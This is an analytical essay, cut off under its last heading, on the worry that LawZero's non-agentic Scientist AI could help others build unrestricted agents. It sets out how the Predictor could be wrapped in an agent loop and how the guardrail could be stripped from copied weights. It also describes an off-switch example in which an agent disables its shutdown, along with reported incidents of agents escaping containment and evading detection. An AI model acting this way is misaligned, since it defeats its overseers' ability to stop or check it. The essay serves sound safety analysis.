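# The dual-use objection to Scientist AI: could a non-agentic predictor help others build dangerous agents?

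## Scientist AI and the objection to it

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing any goals in it. The idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in 2025, is trying to build it. A user would give the system a statement, such as "this compound lowers blood pressure", along with some measurements of the compound. The system would return the probability that the statement is true, with an explanation. Its trained core, which takes in the statement and returns the probability, is called the Predictor.

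Bengio offers Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions to reach goals. The leading AI companies put most of their effort into agents. Bengio thinks a capable enough agent could escape human control, and that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule this out. A non-agentic system, which has no goals of its own and no means to act on the world, would avoid this problem and could still do a lot of what people want from AI.

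The dual-use objection is about what other people might do with Scientist AI. Even if it works exactly as LawZero hopes, another developer might use it to build an agent sooner than they otherwise could, and then run that agent without effective safeguards (an "unrestricted agent"). In that case, a system that is safe in itself could make the world less safe.

### From a blog post to a funded laboratory

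The proposal goes back to *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 post on Bengio's website, which described an AI modelled on a theoretical physicist who never runs an experiment. It would read the scientific literature and other people's data and come up with theories to explain them. Because it would take no actions, its builders could get useful work out of it without first solving the alignment problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

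The post divided the work between two neural networks. One of them, the "AI Scientist" proper, generates theories, and generates each about as often as its probability given the data warrants: P(theory | data). The other learns from the first to answer questions. In principle it does so by working out what each theory predicts and averaging the predictions, with more weight on the likelier theories:

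P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over all theories.

Bengio called this question-answering network the "AI Agent" because people can act on its answers, for instance when they ask how to achieve a goal. He pointed out that if the question also includes fresh sensory measurements, the network can steer actions in the world. He thought the theory generator on its own was the safest kind of AI.

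By February 2025 the two networks had become parts of one system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a Scientist AI made up of a world model, which generates theories, and an "inference machine", which answers questions. The job that belonged to the "AI Agent" in 2023 is now part of a system that its designers describe as non-agentic. That description is consistent, because a network that answers questions does not act unless somebody connects it to something, but the dual-use objection rests mainly on the system's ability to answer questions.

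Most of the 2025 paper's first half is about why agents are dangerous. Developers currently train AI largely by having it imitate people and by rewarding it for results, and Bengio and colleagues think that both methods can produce goals that nobody intended. They worry most about self-preservation, because staying switched on helps with almost any other goal. An agent with this goal that had become more capable than the people in charge of it would have reason to deceive or disable them. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely this is, but they argue from the precautionary principle that developers should look for a safer route first when the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown.

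Bengio founded LawZero to follow that route. In its launch notice of 3 June, LawZero (2025) described a team of more than 15 researchers and a nonprofit structure that would insulate the work from market and government pressure. It named donors, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but did not give the amount raised. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put the funding at $30 million. Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025) also gave US$30 million for the launch, and more than US$35 million by late August. The $40 million reported in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026, is probably the same money in Canadian dollars.

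In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration that listed LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, the two governments announced funding for LawZero of up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), though some headlines left out the "up to". According to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the project as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". That goal fits slightly awkwardly with the wish to keep government pressure out, and it means that the question of who may use Scientist AI is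 already partly political.

Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research now pointed to a technical solution. But Scientist AI is still a design, and Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The arguments for and against the system therefore depend on what a finished version would be like.

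### What it is for

Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses. Scientists could use the system to generate hypotheses and choose experiments in fields such as medicine. Companies that run agents could use it as a guardrail that estimates how much harm a proposed action would cause and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold. AI researchers could use it to help build superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than people, more safely than they could with agents as assistants.

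The guardrail comes first in LawZero's plans. Be Giant named Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples of the systems whose actions the guardrail would check.

The use in AI research is the most relevant here, and its wording has changed. In the 2025 paper, the aim is to help build "even smarter" AIs. LawZero now describes the aim more mildly on its research page, as advancing the understanding of AI's risks and how to avoid them. The stronger aim remains, though. In *Introducing LawZero*, the post announcing the organisation, Bengio said that he wanted eventually to explore using Scientist AI as a foundation for designing safe AI agents, as well as for guarding against unsafe ones. Under that plan, research on agents is one of the system's intended uses, and it differs from the feared use in who does the research and how careful they are.

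### What "non-agentic" means

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into three components, which they call pillars.

Intelligence is knowledge together with the ability to learn, reason and draw inferences from it.

Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so its capacity to change anything. The authors' example of someone with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but cannot act on the world. An AI with internet access has a great many, even without a robot body. (A human executive can do the whole job remotely.)

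Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing, but an image classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities does not. If the classifier's programmer counts mistakes about one class twice as heavily as mistakes about another, it acquires a small preference. Language models are a middle case. A model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals in this sense, but developers usually add some by training it further to follow instructions and please its users. Even without that training, someone can write a goal into the prompt and have the model produce what a person with that goal would probably have written.

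According to the Scientist AI proposal, an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one of them should be enough to prevent most ways of losing control. The proposal restricts both affordances and goal-directedness as deliberate redundancy. The only action open to Scientist AI is to compute a probabilistic answer, and nothing in its design should make it prefer one state of the world to another. LawZero describes the plan as limiting these two components while pursuing intelligence.

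Scientist AI could have been designed as a narrow system. The 2025 paper also discusses narrow AI, such as a system that only drives cars, which is less risky mainly because it lacks general intelligence. A narrow Scientist AI would be much less useful to somebody who wanted to build a general agent, but it would also be much less useful to everyone else, and it is not what LawZero intends to build.

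The dual-use objection arises because Scientist AI's designers can remove goals and affordances only from their own system, and others can easily supply both. Anyone can think of a goal, and ordinary program code can send commands to a computer or a machine. General intelligence is the component that takes enormous effort to produce, and LawZero intends to supply it.

### The objection in five premises

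Bengio recognized part of the problem from the start. In the 2023 post, he suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers could prove them safe, but conceded that guidelines for safe AI would not stop others from building unsafe systems. Some would do so for military or commercial advantage, and a few because they want AI to replace humanity. Bengio called this a political challenge and wondered whether the current world order could meet it.

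He did not discuss there whether the safe system would make the unsafe one easier to build, but readers raised the question almost at once. In a forum discussion of the post that year, one commenter liked the proposal and thought that AI development should go no further than tools of this kind, but added that "once you have these, the step to agentic AGI seems tiny". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can across most tasks.) The commenter thought that step might take only something like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop so that it could work through a task by itself.

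Bengio had cited international agreements on human cloning as a precedent. The commenter partly accepted the comparison but argued that holding back from cloning is easier because it disgusts people more than AGI does and earns less money. The commenter thought it would probably be safer not to have the temptation at all. Another reader answered that the restraint need only last until the tools had helped to solve alignment. The reply was that an aligned AI would most likely be aligned with somebody in particular.

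Remarks like these leave most of the argument unstated. The reconstruction below sets out what the argument needs in order to work, though neither Bengio nor his early readers put it in this form.

1. A Scientist AI worth having must be about as capable as the leading AI systems.
2. Such a system shortens the route to agents, either by conversion (somebody puts the Predictor in a loop that chooses actions and feeds back the results) or by research acceleration (somebody uses its answers to develop separate agents faster).
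3. Developers who would leave those agents unrestricted will obtain the system, its method or its results.
4. No restriction prevents this without giving up most of the benefit.
5. The added danger exceeds the danger the system removes.

If all five are true, building Scientist AI makes things worse on balance, even if it does only what its designers intended.

Most of the support for premise 1 comes from Scientist AI's proponents. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it guards, because the agent might otherwise get around it. A Scientist AI that guards the leading agents therefore has to keep up with them. The requirement is weaker for scientific work, where a modest system that is very good at, say, protein chemistry could be valuable.

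Premise 2 names two routes, conversion and research acceleration, so refuting it requires ruling out both. Showing that a Predictor makes a poor agent would address only conversion. Proponents already grant that conversion can happen. The 2025 paper warns that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an "unguarded agent" for military or economic ends, and that this could lead to a loss of human control, the outcome Scientist AI is meant to prevent. Proponents have not granted that conversion would be quick, or that it would produce a better agent than developers could build by other means. Research acceleration is a separate problem, because a tool that helps careful researchers design superintelligence will presumably help careless ones too, unless its help is somehow specific to safety.

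Premise 3 requires both that reckless developers exist and that they would get hold of something useful, and the first is easier to support. Bengio and colleagues list profit, military rivalry and wishful thinking among the forces that drive companies and states towards powerful agents, and cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion US dollars. Of the things reckless developers might obtain, a stolen copy of the Predictor would help them most directly. With only the training method, they would still need the data and the computing power. Results spread most easily, since scientists normally publish them. LawZero has said that AI should be "a global public good", an attractive principle that is hard to reconcile with keeping any of the three secret.

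Premise 4 has to mention the benefit because LawZero could always keep the system from reckless developers (barring theft) by never letting anyone outside use it. That would sacrifice nearly all of the system's value, so it is not a counterexample to the premise. The important question is whether there is a workable arrangement in between, where hospitals and laboratories get answers, the system serves as a guardrail for agents, and developers of unrestricted agents get very little from it. Bengio and colleagues think that guardrails built from Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law can all help. They also stress that technical measures alone will not be enough, and call for regulation and international treaties.

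Premise 5 compares the harm that Scientist AI would prevent with the harm it would add, and the first four premises could all be true without settling that comparison. Scientist AI might block dangerous actions by agents that companies are going to build anyway. It might also make it easier for governments to agree on limits for agents, since their countries could have many of the benefits of AI without agents, as Bengio and colleagues hope. The harm it would add should be measured by the counterfactual gain, meaning how much sooner or better a developer could build an agent because the Predictor exists. The gain is zero if a reckless developer would have built an equally good agent in the same month without the Predictor, however much the developer used it, but a gain of a year could matter a great deal.

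Nobody can measure either side yet. Someone who rejects premise 5 but accepts the other premises still has a reason to care about who gets access, because a project that does more good than harm can still do avoidable harm.

### Two other objections

Critics of Scientist AI have at least two other worries that are easy to confuse with this one.

One concern is that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which shades its answers to bring about outcomes it prefers. Bengio and colleagues propose several defences, such as keeping the training objective independent of the real world and having the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist. If those defences fail, Scientist AI is itself unsafe. The dual-use objection applies even to a Predictor that is honest and has no goals. In one respect it is stronger in that case, because a Predictor whose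 answers are reliable is a better component for somebody else's agent.

The other worry is that people will use the system to make weapons. The Scientist AI paper distinguishes a user who exploits the system to design a bioweapon, an explosive or a propaganda campaign from a user who turns it into an agent. The distinction is slightly less clear where the paper first explains how conversion would work, because the goal in its example is to build a dangerous new weapon. In the weapons case a person uses an answer to do serious harm, while in the agent case the person uses the answers to run or build another system, which then chooses its own actions, including some that the person who built it may not have wanted.

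The difference affects what a safeguard has to detect. A request for help with a pathogen is often suspicious in itself, but a request for help training a neural network more efficiently might come from a hospital, a university, LawZero's own staff or a company rushing to build an unrestricted agent, and they might all word it the same way.

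## What the safety argument covers and what it leaves out

Most of LawZero's theoretical work addresses the worry that a Predictor might acquire hidden goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents the main result, arguing that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Someone can accept this whole argument and still raise the dual-use objection.

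The safety argument addresses "implicit agency", the paper's term for the unintended goals a model can acquire through imitation and reward. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Scientist AI should be able to predict such behaviour without engaging in it.

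### What the Predictor estimates

In the paper's formulas, Q is the Predictor. A query consists of a statement y and some context x, and Q(y | x) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that y is true given x.

This number should come as close as possible to a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a hypothesis deserves once the evidence is in. The calculation starts from a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before anyone has seen the evidence. Multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a compound has a 20% prior chance of lowering blood pressure, and a trial goes well. If a trial goes well 60% of the time with a compound that works and 10% of the time with one that doesn't, then

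P(works | good trial) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

In Scientist AI, the hypotheses are causal models of the whole world, and the prior favours models with short descriptions. There are too many models to sum over, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. The network's training objective reaches zero only if it matches the posterior on every query in a large fixed family.

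Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in a narrow sense, meaning that the posterior depends only on the prior, the data and the range of models under consideration, and not on what will happen when somebody reads the answer. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the safety argument measures harm by the posterior and not by the truth. If the data contain too little information to reveal some hazard, an honest Predictor will miss it.

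### Separating facts from what people said

A language model that has only learned to continue text will answer a question about the shape of the Earth with whatever a writer would probably have written next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a similar problem with a model that predicts camera images. The model reveals only what the cameras will show, which may differ from what is happening if someone has tampered with the cameras.

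LawZero's answer is contextualization, which converts every source into one of two kinds of record before training starts. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a source said something at a given time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on a web page that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The training data records as fact only that the Society made this claim on its page in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth is unrecorded and whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

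In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with text asserting that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would pick up the claim, but a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make it, without necessarily treating it as more likely to be true. Text in which people express goals should likewise become evidence about those people, and training doesn't reward the network for imitating them.

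Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm for it. They also have to assume that the factual form of a question keeps its meaning in fields such as politics and psychology, where almost all the data are records of what somebody said. They propose tests of this assumption, such as checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases.

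Contextualization does not remove information about agents. The authors argue that a good Predictor could reproduce the output of an ordinary language model. If a document begins "The plan is to", the probability that the next word is "wait" is the probability that the document continues in any of the ways that start with "wait". Asking the Predictor for this probability for every possible next word gives exactly what a language model produces. The authors offer this construction as a reason to think that Scientist AI would lose none of a language model's expressive power, but they have not tested it on a trained system. If it works, somebody who wanted an imitation of a goal-seeking person could get one by asking the Predictor the right questions.

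### The Explainer

The network can answer a query at once, or more slowly with help from a second trained model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements relevant to the answer. The network estimates how likely those statements are and how likely the answer is if they hold, and the system averages the results.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge will survive the winter, and the Explainer proposes "the steel has corroded". If Q gives corrosion a probability of 0.3, survival with corrosion 0.5 and survival without it 0.95, the average is

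0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815.

This is the averaging over theories from Bengio's 2023 post, limited to a few relevant statements because the full sum is impossible to compute. The user can also read the proposed statements as an explanation.

During training, the Explainer must also include the truth of each claim among the possible reasons the source made it. This forces the network to assign a probability to the claim itself, even in fields where nobody has recorded the facts directly.

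Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer will sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator, Q, then judges them. The safety argument therefore relies entirely on Q rather than on the Explainer. The written explanations help with checking Q, but they cover only what the system can put into words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain other information that never appears in them.

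### Training that ignores consequences

A forecast can change what it forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to make the prediction come true. Earlier researchers feared that "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, might do something similar. Bengio explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if developers reward an oracle for its future accuracy, it may learn to lie to people to get more computing power, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

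The consequence-invariance rule is meant to prevent this. Training may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of past data, but never for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for what it brings about in the world, as well as subtler feedback, such as releasing several versions of the network and keeping the one whose forecasts did best. Developers may include what they observe after release in a larger dataset, but only to train a later Predictor.

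The rule allows the Predictor to learn about consequences, which it must do because the guardrail depends on questions such as "what would happen if the system released this answer?" Training can penalize a poor forecast of a disaster, but it cannot penalize the Predictor for helping to cause one or reward it for preventing one.

A stricter, mathematical version covers any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way, so training cannot favour one of two equally likely futures. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right is whatever probability the Predictor outputs, provided it is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any output in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone would leave the Predictor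 free to steer the counter. But if the Predictor must be symmetric between left and right, any push to the right at position 5 requires an equal push to the left at position −5, so it cannot steer the counter towards +10 from both positions.

The predictor can still push the counter to zero, because that behaviour is unchanged by the mirror symmetry. The paper acknowledges this. It adds that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be put into words, which it does not analyse. It also notes that the strict version is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

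### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The theorem starts with a harmful event that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, *running behind its guardrail*, it would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers. To get past the guardrail, it would usually have to underestimate harm repeatedly, in ways that serve the same outcome.

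Next, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. An untrained network has random weights, so it is a random draw from these Predictors. The bound depends on two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

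At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one random Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

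The proof is short. At any point in training, the Predictor is in some band, and within each band its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. Its overall chance of being dangerous is an average over the bands, so it has the same bound. The bound doesn't change when training moves the Predictor into much better bands, as it must for the system to be useful.

The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not prove it.

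For R_shell, the paper argues that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation with each of 100 users before all of them came to severe harm. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper says that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it assumes independence, and errors in a neural network are often related. A network that had wrongly learned that slow persuasion does little harm might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. The appendix allows for something like this, since it notes that harmful errors can be much less rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

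The bands that matter most pose a further difficulty, because R_shell also covers random networks that happen to predict extremely well. These are so rare that nobody can collect a sample and count the dangerous ones. We also can't presume they are harmless on the grounds that they can't do anything, as we can with a typical random network.

For C_bad, the argument is that no training signal points towards the dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental correlation with something it does reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* had earlier argued that prediction offers more hope of avoiding hidden goals than other training goals do, because it is such a simple objective. The argument is a plausible reason to expect C_bad to be small, but it doesn't establish how small.

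Nobody can currently compute either factor directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

Besides the theorem, the wider safety case requires the prior and the data to be neutral, meaning that nobody has engineered them to steer the answers. The posterior must also be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. Even if each answer is acceptable, this may not hold, because many small risks can add up. The claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power.

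The guarantees also require LawZero to train the network from scratch. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said that fine-tuning an existing model would lose them, although he thought it worth doing as a cheaper demonstration. He also thought the mathematics would probably not apply to the earliest versions. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

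### What the authors exclude

Bengio and colleagues say that two problems would remain even if all of these assumptions were true and LawZero trained an honest Predictor with no goals. Their argument does not cover people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm, or the safety of agentic systems built on top of one. They end the abstract by acknowledging that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

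LawZero repeated both exclusions in the press release and added that it is now researching agentic extensions. Bengio made the same distinction in the interview he recorded in April. He said the guarantee is that the AI won't do something bad "of its own accord", and that it doesn't cover bad people using the AI for something bad.

These limits are reasonable for a paper about training, because it is hard to predict from training how a stranger will use the finished network. The paper also excludes hostile queries and interactions between several Predictors. But the dual-use objection remains unanswered, because it does not depend on the theorem being wrong.

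The theorem's definition of danger makes the gap wider than the list of exclusions suggests. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly counts as safe if a guardrail withholds its harmful answers. Without the guardrail, the same Predictor answers any question with the same accurate probabilities. The theorem covers only a Predictor with a guardrail, so it no longer applies, even though the Predictor has not become dishonest or acquired a goal.

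### Where the restraint is

Scientist AI's refusals come from the Scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor. The Predictor itself answers every query. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. The Scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, gets 30%, and returns "noprediction" instead. The Predictor has already computed the 55% by then, so a person running their own copy could print it.

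LawZero says its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer". The resulting Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no motivation to uphold that principle. LawZero considers this an advantage, which is a sound view for its own purposes, since a network that preferred some outcomes to others might skew its answers to bring them about. The drawback is that all of the restraint on misuse is in code outside the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the network), so somebody with the weights could run the network without that code.

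Developers of ordinary chatbots train refusals into the weights, but people who have the weights can usually train them away, so Scientist AI would not be giving up a strong barrier. Getting round the Scaffold would take even less work, though. Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". A user who can only send queries through LawZero's own servers could not simply remove it, so the protection depends on how far LawZero could limit everyone to that kind of access.

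The guardrail also requires the Predictor to forecast harm accurately, an ability that a malicious developer would want. Bengio and colleagues insist that training give substantial weight to questions about harm, because the guardrail is only as good as the answers. The guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without each proposed action. A program that chose the actions that raise that probability most would use the same estimates. Any accurate forecaster of harm could be misused this way, but LawZero's design specifically requires accuracy about harm.

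### Whether honesty makes a better planner

An agent that plans has to estimate how likely each action is to achieve its goal, and an honest Predictor should do this better than a model that flatters or deceives. Suppose a developer favours a plan with a 30% chance of success, and another plan has a 60% chance. An honest Predictor would rate the second plan higher, so the agent would choose it. If a flattering model gave the developer's plan a 90% chance, the agent would choose the worse plan. A deceptive model could be worse still, since it might give good estimates until it could gain from giving a bad one.

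A model is calibrated if things it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Calibration matters less for a single choice than for a long plan, because a model that is overconfident about everything can still rank the options correctly. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance. A model that gives each step a 99% chance will give the plan about 90%, and an agent relying on it will start the plan when it should have looked for a better one.

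Bengio told 80,000 Hours that reasoning about what is true gives "a very strong edge" in actions as well as predictions, and that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models. Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted this because AI companies would otherwise be investing more in the approach. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Neither could cite a measurement, because no full Scientist AI exists.

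If Bengio is right, he has strengthened the second premise of the dual-use objection, that the Predictor shortens the route to agents. An honest Predictor might also make a reckless developer less hesitant to run a powerful agent without safeguards, because the Predictor's honesty removes one source of the risk that the agent has hidden goals and will turn on its owner. But planning requires something to propose actions as well as accurate probabilities, and an agent built from the Predictor might be slow or expensive compared with agents that learned by practice.

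### A safe component in an unsafe system

An agent can also acquire dangerous aims that none of its parts have. Suppose a program queries the Predictor for the probability that a task will succeed under two courses of action. The probability is 90% if the agent leaves its off switch alone and 93% if it disables the switch first, because then nobody can interrupt it. Even if both answers are honest and correct, a program that always takes the action with the higher probability of success will disable the switch.

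The Predictor has no preference for staying on, and the developer may never have thought about the switch. Disabling the switch results from selecting actions by their chance of success, which Bengio and colleagues blame for self-preservation in agents generally. A guardrail could block this if the developer had installed one that counted disabling the switch as a harm. So an honest Predictor would protect a careless developer from goals hidden in the network, but not from the side effects of the goal the developer chose.

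The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that a Scaffold might call an untrusted agentic model as well as the Predictor, and that the resulting system may then be agentic even though the Predictor is not.

Their theorem covers every Predictor that training might produce, but only in one arrangement, which includes the guardrail. The dual-use objection is about all the programs that people might write around a Predictor, and one good Predictor is enough for it to apply. No guarantee could cover all of those programs, because some of them would search for the most harmful action available. A guarantee for one agent is more realistic, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can provide one for the agent LawZero wants to build. That would help people who adopt LawZero's agent. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to determine what conditions other Scaffolds would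 have to satisfy, and the developer of an unrestricted agent could ignore those conditions.

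## Turning a predictor into an agent

Somebody who wanted to convert the Predictor into an agent would not have to write much code. The program needs a goal, some way to act and some way to see what happened. It can get the rest by asking the Predictor questions in a loop:

1. List some actions that are possible now.
2. Ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
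4. Add the action and its result to the next question, and start again.

Suppose the goal is to book a table for eight at a particular restaurant on Friday evening. The program lists three actions. The Predictor estimates a 0.2 chance of success for emailing the restaurant, 0.5 for filling in the form on its website and 0.7 for phoning. The program phones, using speech software, and is told that the restaurant is full at seven but has a table at half past nine. It adds this to its record and queries the Predictor about three new actions. The Predictor estimates 0.3 for joining the waiting list for seven, 0.6 for splitting the party between two small tables and 0.98 for accepting the late table, so the program accepts the late table.

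All the Predictor has done is estimate six probabilities. It has no stake in the dinner, and it doesn't remember the first three questions when it answers the next three. The program holds the goal, and the record attached to each question serves as a memory. In the notation of the previous section, the program picks the action *a* with the highest

Q(goal achieved | record so far, the program does *a*).

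The phrase "the program does *a*" matters because a planner must predict what would happen if it phoned. People who phone restaurants may tend to be regulars, who get tables anyway, so phoning could be correlated with success without causing it. Many statistical models can't distinguish correlation from causation, but Scientist AI's hypotheses are causal models, which are suited to predicting the effects of actions.

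The 0.7 also depends on what the program does after the call. A program that stops at the first refusal is less likely to succeed than one that will accept a later table. So the prediction has to include an assumption about the later steps, or the program has to query the Predictor about whole plans instead of single actions.

### What the designers concede

Bengio and colleagues describe the same loop in their 2025 paper, where somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and then continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action.

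The authors come back to this when explaining why the system will have no memory. An agent usually has an internal state that carries its goals and its picture of its situation over time. Scientist AI would start afresh with every query, so two identical queries would get the same answer. This is supposed to make it harder for a hidden agent to form inside the system. But the authors point out that they could turn the system into an agent by putting its own outputs and new observations into the next query (step 4 of the loop). They intend to avoid this whenever they want a purely non-agentic system, but anyone else who could send queries freely could do it.

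The paper also acknowledges that a user might get some agency without any loop, just by asking for a plan. It mentions two risks. Picking plans with a high probability of success might work much like maximizing a reward, and so bring back the dangers of agents trained that way. And if a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the search for a plan may find loopholes in them. One would expect this, because the paper defines planning as reasoning that aims to predict which sequence of actions will be most successful, which makes a good general predictor already a large part of a planner.

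In *EU CoP's Security Focus*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Bengio said more bluntly that it is "pretty easy" to turn a very powerful non-agentic system into an agentic one. A program stores the goals and, at each step, gives the system the latest action and observation as extra input. His example was ChaosGPT, an agent built in 2023 by running a language model in such a loop. He took this as a reason to keep even an honest predictor under tight security.

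The people who propose Scientist AI and the people who worry about it agree that turning a predictor into an agent takes little programming. It is unclear how good that agent would be. That depends on parts of the loop that are easy to describe but hard to do well, such as listing the possible actions.

### The cost of looking ahead

A program that considers one action at a time will miss plans that start with an unpromising step. If the restaurant keeps its Friday tables for members of a dining club, the best plan might be to join the club first, even though joining doesn't by itself book a table. To find plans like this, the program has to look several steps ahead.

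The time needed to assess every plan grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 plans. If the Predictor takes a second to assess each one, the program needs about 28 hours, and someone else may well have booked the table by then. If another component proposes just three sensible options at each step, there are only 3⁵ = 243 plans, which take about four minutes to assess.

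The saving is useful only if the proposals are good, because even an excellent evaluator is of little use when every plan it is given is poor. If the three proposals include the best option 90% of the time at each step, the best five-step plan is available only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Bengio and colleagues note that agents often don't need the best plan, because several may be good enough.

A developer could use an ordinary language model, which anyone can download, as the proposer that suggests actions. The Predictor might also fill this role, since its designers think it could reproduce a language model's output. The program could query the Predictor for what an experienced person would probably do next, and then for how well that would work.

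LawZero's plans for science would provide something closer still. The 2025 paper proposes using Scientist AI to choose experiments, but again there are far too many possibilities to list. A separate neural network, the experiment generator, would therefore propose experiments, favoring those that should most reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. It would learn largely from imagined experiments, with Scientist AI supplying an outcome for a randomly drawn experiment as if a randomly drawn plausible theory were correct.

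A developer could try the same training method but reward the generator for the probability of achieving some goal instead of the information gained. The generator would then learn to propose actions. The authors say that related methods can make such networks into "approximate combinatorial optimization machines", which can search a huge set of combinations for especially good ones. The research cycle they describe is already a loop in which new results lead to new theories and further experiments. It differs from a goal-seeking agent in that people would carry out or simulate the experiments, a guardrail would reject dangerous ones, and the system would be looking for information.

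A large search also requires the Predictor to be more accurate. If nearly all of the 100,000 plans are hopeless, but the Predictor mistakenly gives about one in every 10,000 a 95% chance of success, then about ten hopeless plans will rank above a sound plan with a true 70% chance. The program picks the plan with the highest rating, so it will pick one of the hopeless ones.

An exact Bayesian posterior would not have this problem on average. If its prior were right, 95% of the plans it rated at 95% would succeed, no matter how hard the program had searched for them. A trained network only approximates the posterior, so it would have the problem to some degree. Trying a plan and watching the result helps, unless the first failure is very damaging. A rough early Predictor could therefore be good enough to answer scientists' questions but disappointing as an agent's planner. The problem will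 become less of an obstacle as LawZero gets closer to its goal of matching the exact posterior.

### Whether the agency is in the model or in its use

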